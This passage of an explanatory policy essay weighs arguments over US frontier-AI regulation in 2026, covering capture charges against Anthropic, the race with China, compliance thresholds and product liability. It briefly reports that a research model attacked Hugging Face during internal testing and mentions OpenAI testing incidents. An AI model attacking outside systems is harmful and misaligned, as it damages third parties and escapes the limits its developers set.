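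### Do companies gain from warning about their own products?

A company can profit from a law that restricts it. Malone News gives the example of the large Chicago meatpackers, who had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 Congress extended inspection, the Treasury kept paying for the inspectors, and smaller packers had to meet the same requirements. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says America's old aviation regulator approved no new major airlines in 40 years. But the 1906 law also gave Americans inspected meat, so a law that helps large companies can still protect the public.

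Townhall's opinion piece also points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, have funded groups that warn about AI. Sacks likewise calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". These connections are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they don't show that a warning is false. Fear of AI may lead people both to fund safety research and to invest in a company they consider careful.

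Qualified evaluators with no connection to the industry are hard to find. Nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs go into the private sector, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She argues that a review process designed with the companies under review cannot be independent. Amodei would let evaluators come directly from the government, which would help if the government could hire enough.

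Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Amodei lists costly choices, including delaying Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its weakened promise to pause, and a draft bill it had shared with Congress.

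Anthropic's draft bill is the best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's federal standard was too weak to justify this. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the text was a basis for discussion and the company would revise the part on state powers. After what happened in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring the department to get a court's approval, although a judge could also have examined the department's evidence.

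By 30 November Amodei was asking for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules in most areas. He also answered a September complaint that he had ignored liability. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a company should remain liable for harm even if it has complied with the new rules. Those positions would cost Anthropic money, which is evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge. If Congress writes them into a bill, whether Anthropic's lobbyists support it will be better evidence. Documents from the Federal Trade Commission and state investigations could also show whether executives say the same things in private.

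The critics also have financial interests, so their arguments deserve the same treatment as Amodei's. Nvidia sells more chips when companies train more models, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, ABC News reports. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 90 days while Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. With a 60-day wait, those leads would disappear after three and six generations.

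This is close to a worst case. The wait would stop a company only from using a new model to improve later ones, so its other research could continue. Chinese developers also learn partly from American models, for instance by training their own models on the output of American ones (distillation), so slower American progress would slow them down as well.

HotAir argues that the lead is already small. It cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra. The index covers only released models, and one small difference in scores is weak evidence of who is ahead in research. Still, if the lead is that small, a national slowdown is riskier than Amodei suggests.

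Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter restrictions on China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also block remote Chinese access to data centers and protect model weights from theft. These controls would gain less time if, as Huang warns, they made China self-sufficient in chips sooner.

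The restrictions also make it harder to cooperate with China, as Amodei hopes to do. After his September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to HotAir. But China's AI safety framework warns about AI that speeds up its own improvement, so officials there recognise at least one of the dangers Amodei describes.

Sacks's position also seems inconsistent. If Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, as he says, a short slowdown should not let China win. He could answer that companies can end a voluntary slowdown whenever they like, but a slow approval system might last for decades. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, argues in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China has been closing the gap, but not because America has too much AI regulation. The United States still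 has very little, although this does not show that a new law would be harmless.

People who want a global ban argue instead that nobody should be in the race. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would not, China is not his real reason for rejecting a pause.

Researchers could measure the effect of a slowdown by giving the same private tests to the best American and Chinese models before and after it. If the gap stayed roughly the same, that would suggest Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Anthropic's delay until January is too short, and involves too few companies, to provide that evidence.

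### Would compliance costs exclude small firms?

Sacks extends his complaint about the fixed cost of audits from start-ups to the many small custom models inside businesses, for which he says the system "does not work at all", as VandeHei and Allen report. Amodei replies that his rules are for frontier companies. In the framework that Anthropic published in June, they apply only to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (figures from The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

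HotAir quotes a critic who complains that Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. Today's frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is only 1% of the current frontier, and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The complaint would be serious if computing power were the only test, but the financial test would still exempt a start-up that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and a business that adapted one for its own use. Whether the draft bill for Congress has the same financial test therefore matters more than the FLOP figure.

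Even with an exemption for small companies, compliance can take a larger share of revenue from companies just above the threshold than from the largest ones. If it cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. Some companies might stay small to avoid the cost.

Opponents also worry that officials will lower the thresholds later. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill whose full licensing scheme covers only companies with very large revenues and AI spending. To prevent this, Congress could set the thresholds in the statute, but thresholds based on computing power go out of date quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's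 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Researchers could begin to test his claim in California, where a law has been in force since January 2026, by counting how many developers stop growing, sell themselves or leave the market as they approach its thresholds.

### Are existing laws enough?

Sacks would rely mainly on product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products do. This gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring an official to approve each model, and it costs a harmless start-up very little. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it went public, has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $15 billion, so liability alone gives it far too little reason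 to prevent the disaster.

Liability may work well for smaller harms, especially if insurers begin to charge careless developers more. It applies less clearly to internal tests, since the research model that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was not a product. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far other general laws can cover such tests. If the court orders secure testing and OpenAI's incidents become much rarer, Sacks will have a stronger case that Congress doesn't need to create a new regulator.

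Antitrust law may also hinder a slowdown, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking it. Sacks accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting an exemption to form a cartel. Amodei does want the government to mediate or permit some talks between competitors. An agreement to run the same safety test is much easier to defend than an agreement on when to release products, because a company that passes the test is still free to compete.

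Sacks's most serious objection to a new regulator concerns political power. Freedom Bunker reports that he predicts officials who can block a model will demand changes to what it says, resulting in "a surveillance and censorship state". A law could reduce this danger by listing the risks that justify a block and letting companies appeal to a court. Before the November election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a block in federal court. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority would also have kept that authority from defining what an AI may say.

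The government has already used export law to force two models offline in one evening, without publishing its evidence, so Congress would not avoid the problem by doing nothing. Sacks defended the order.
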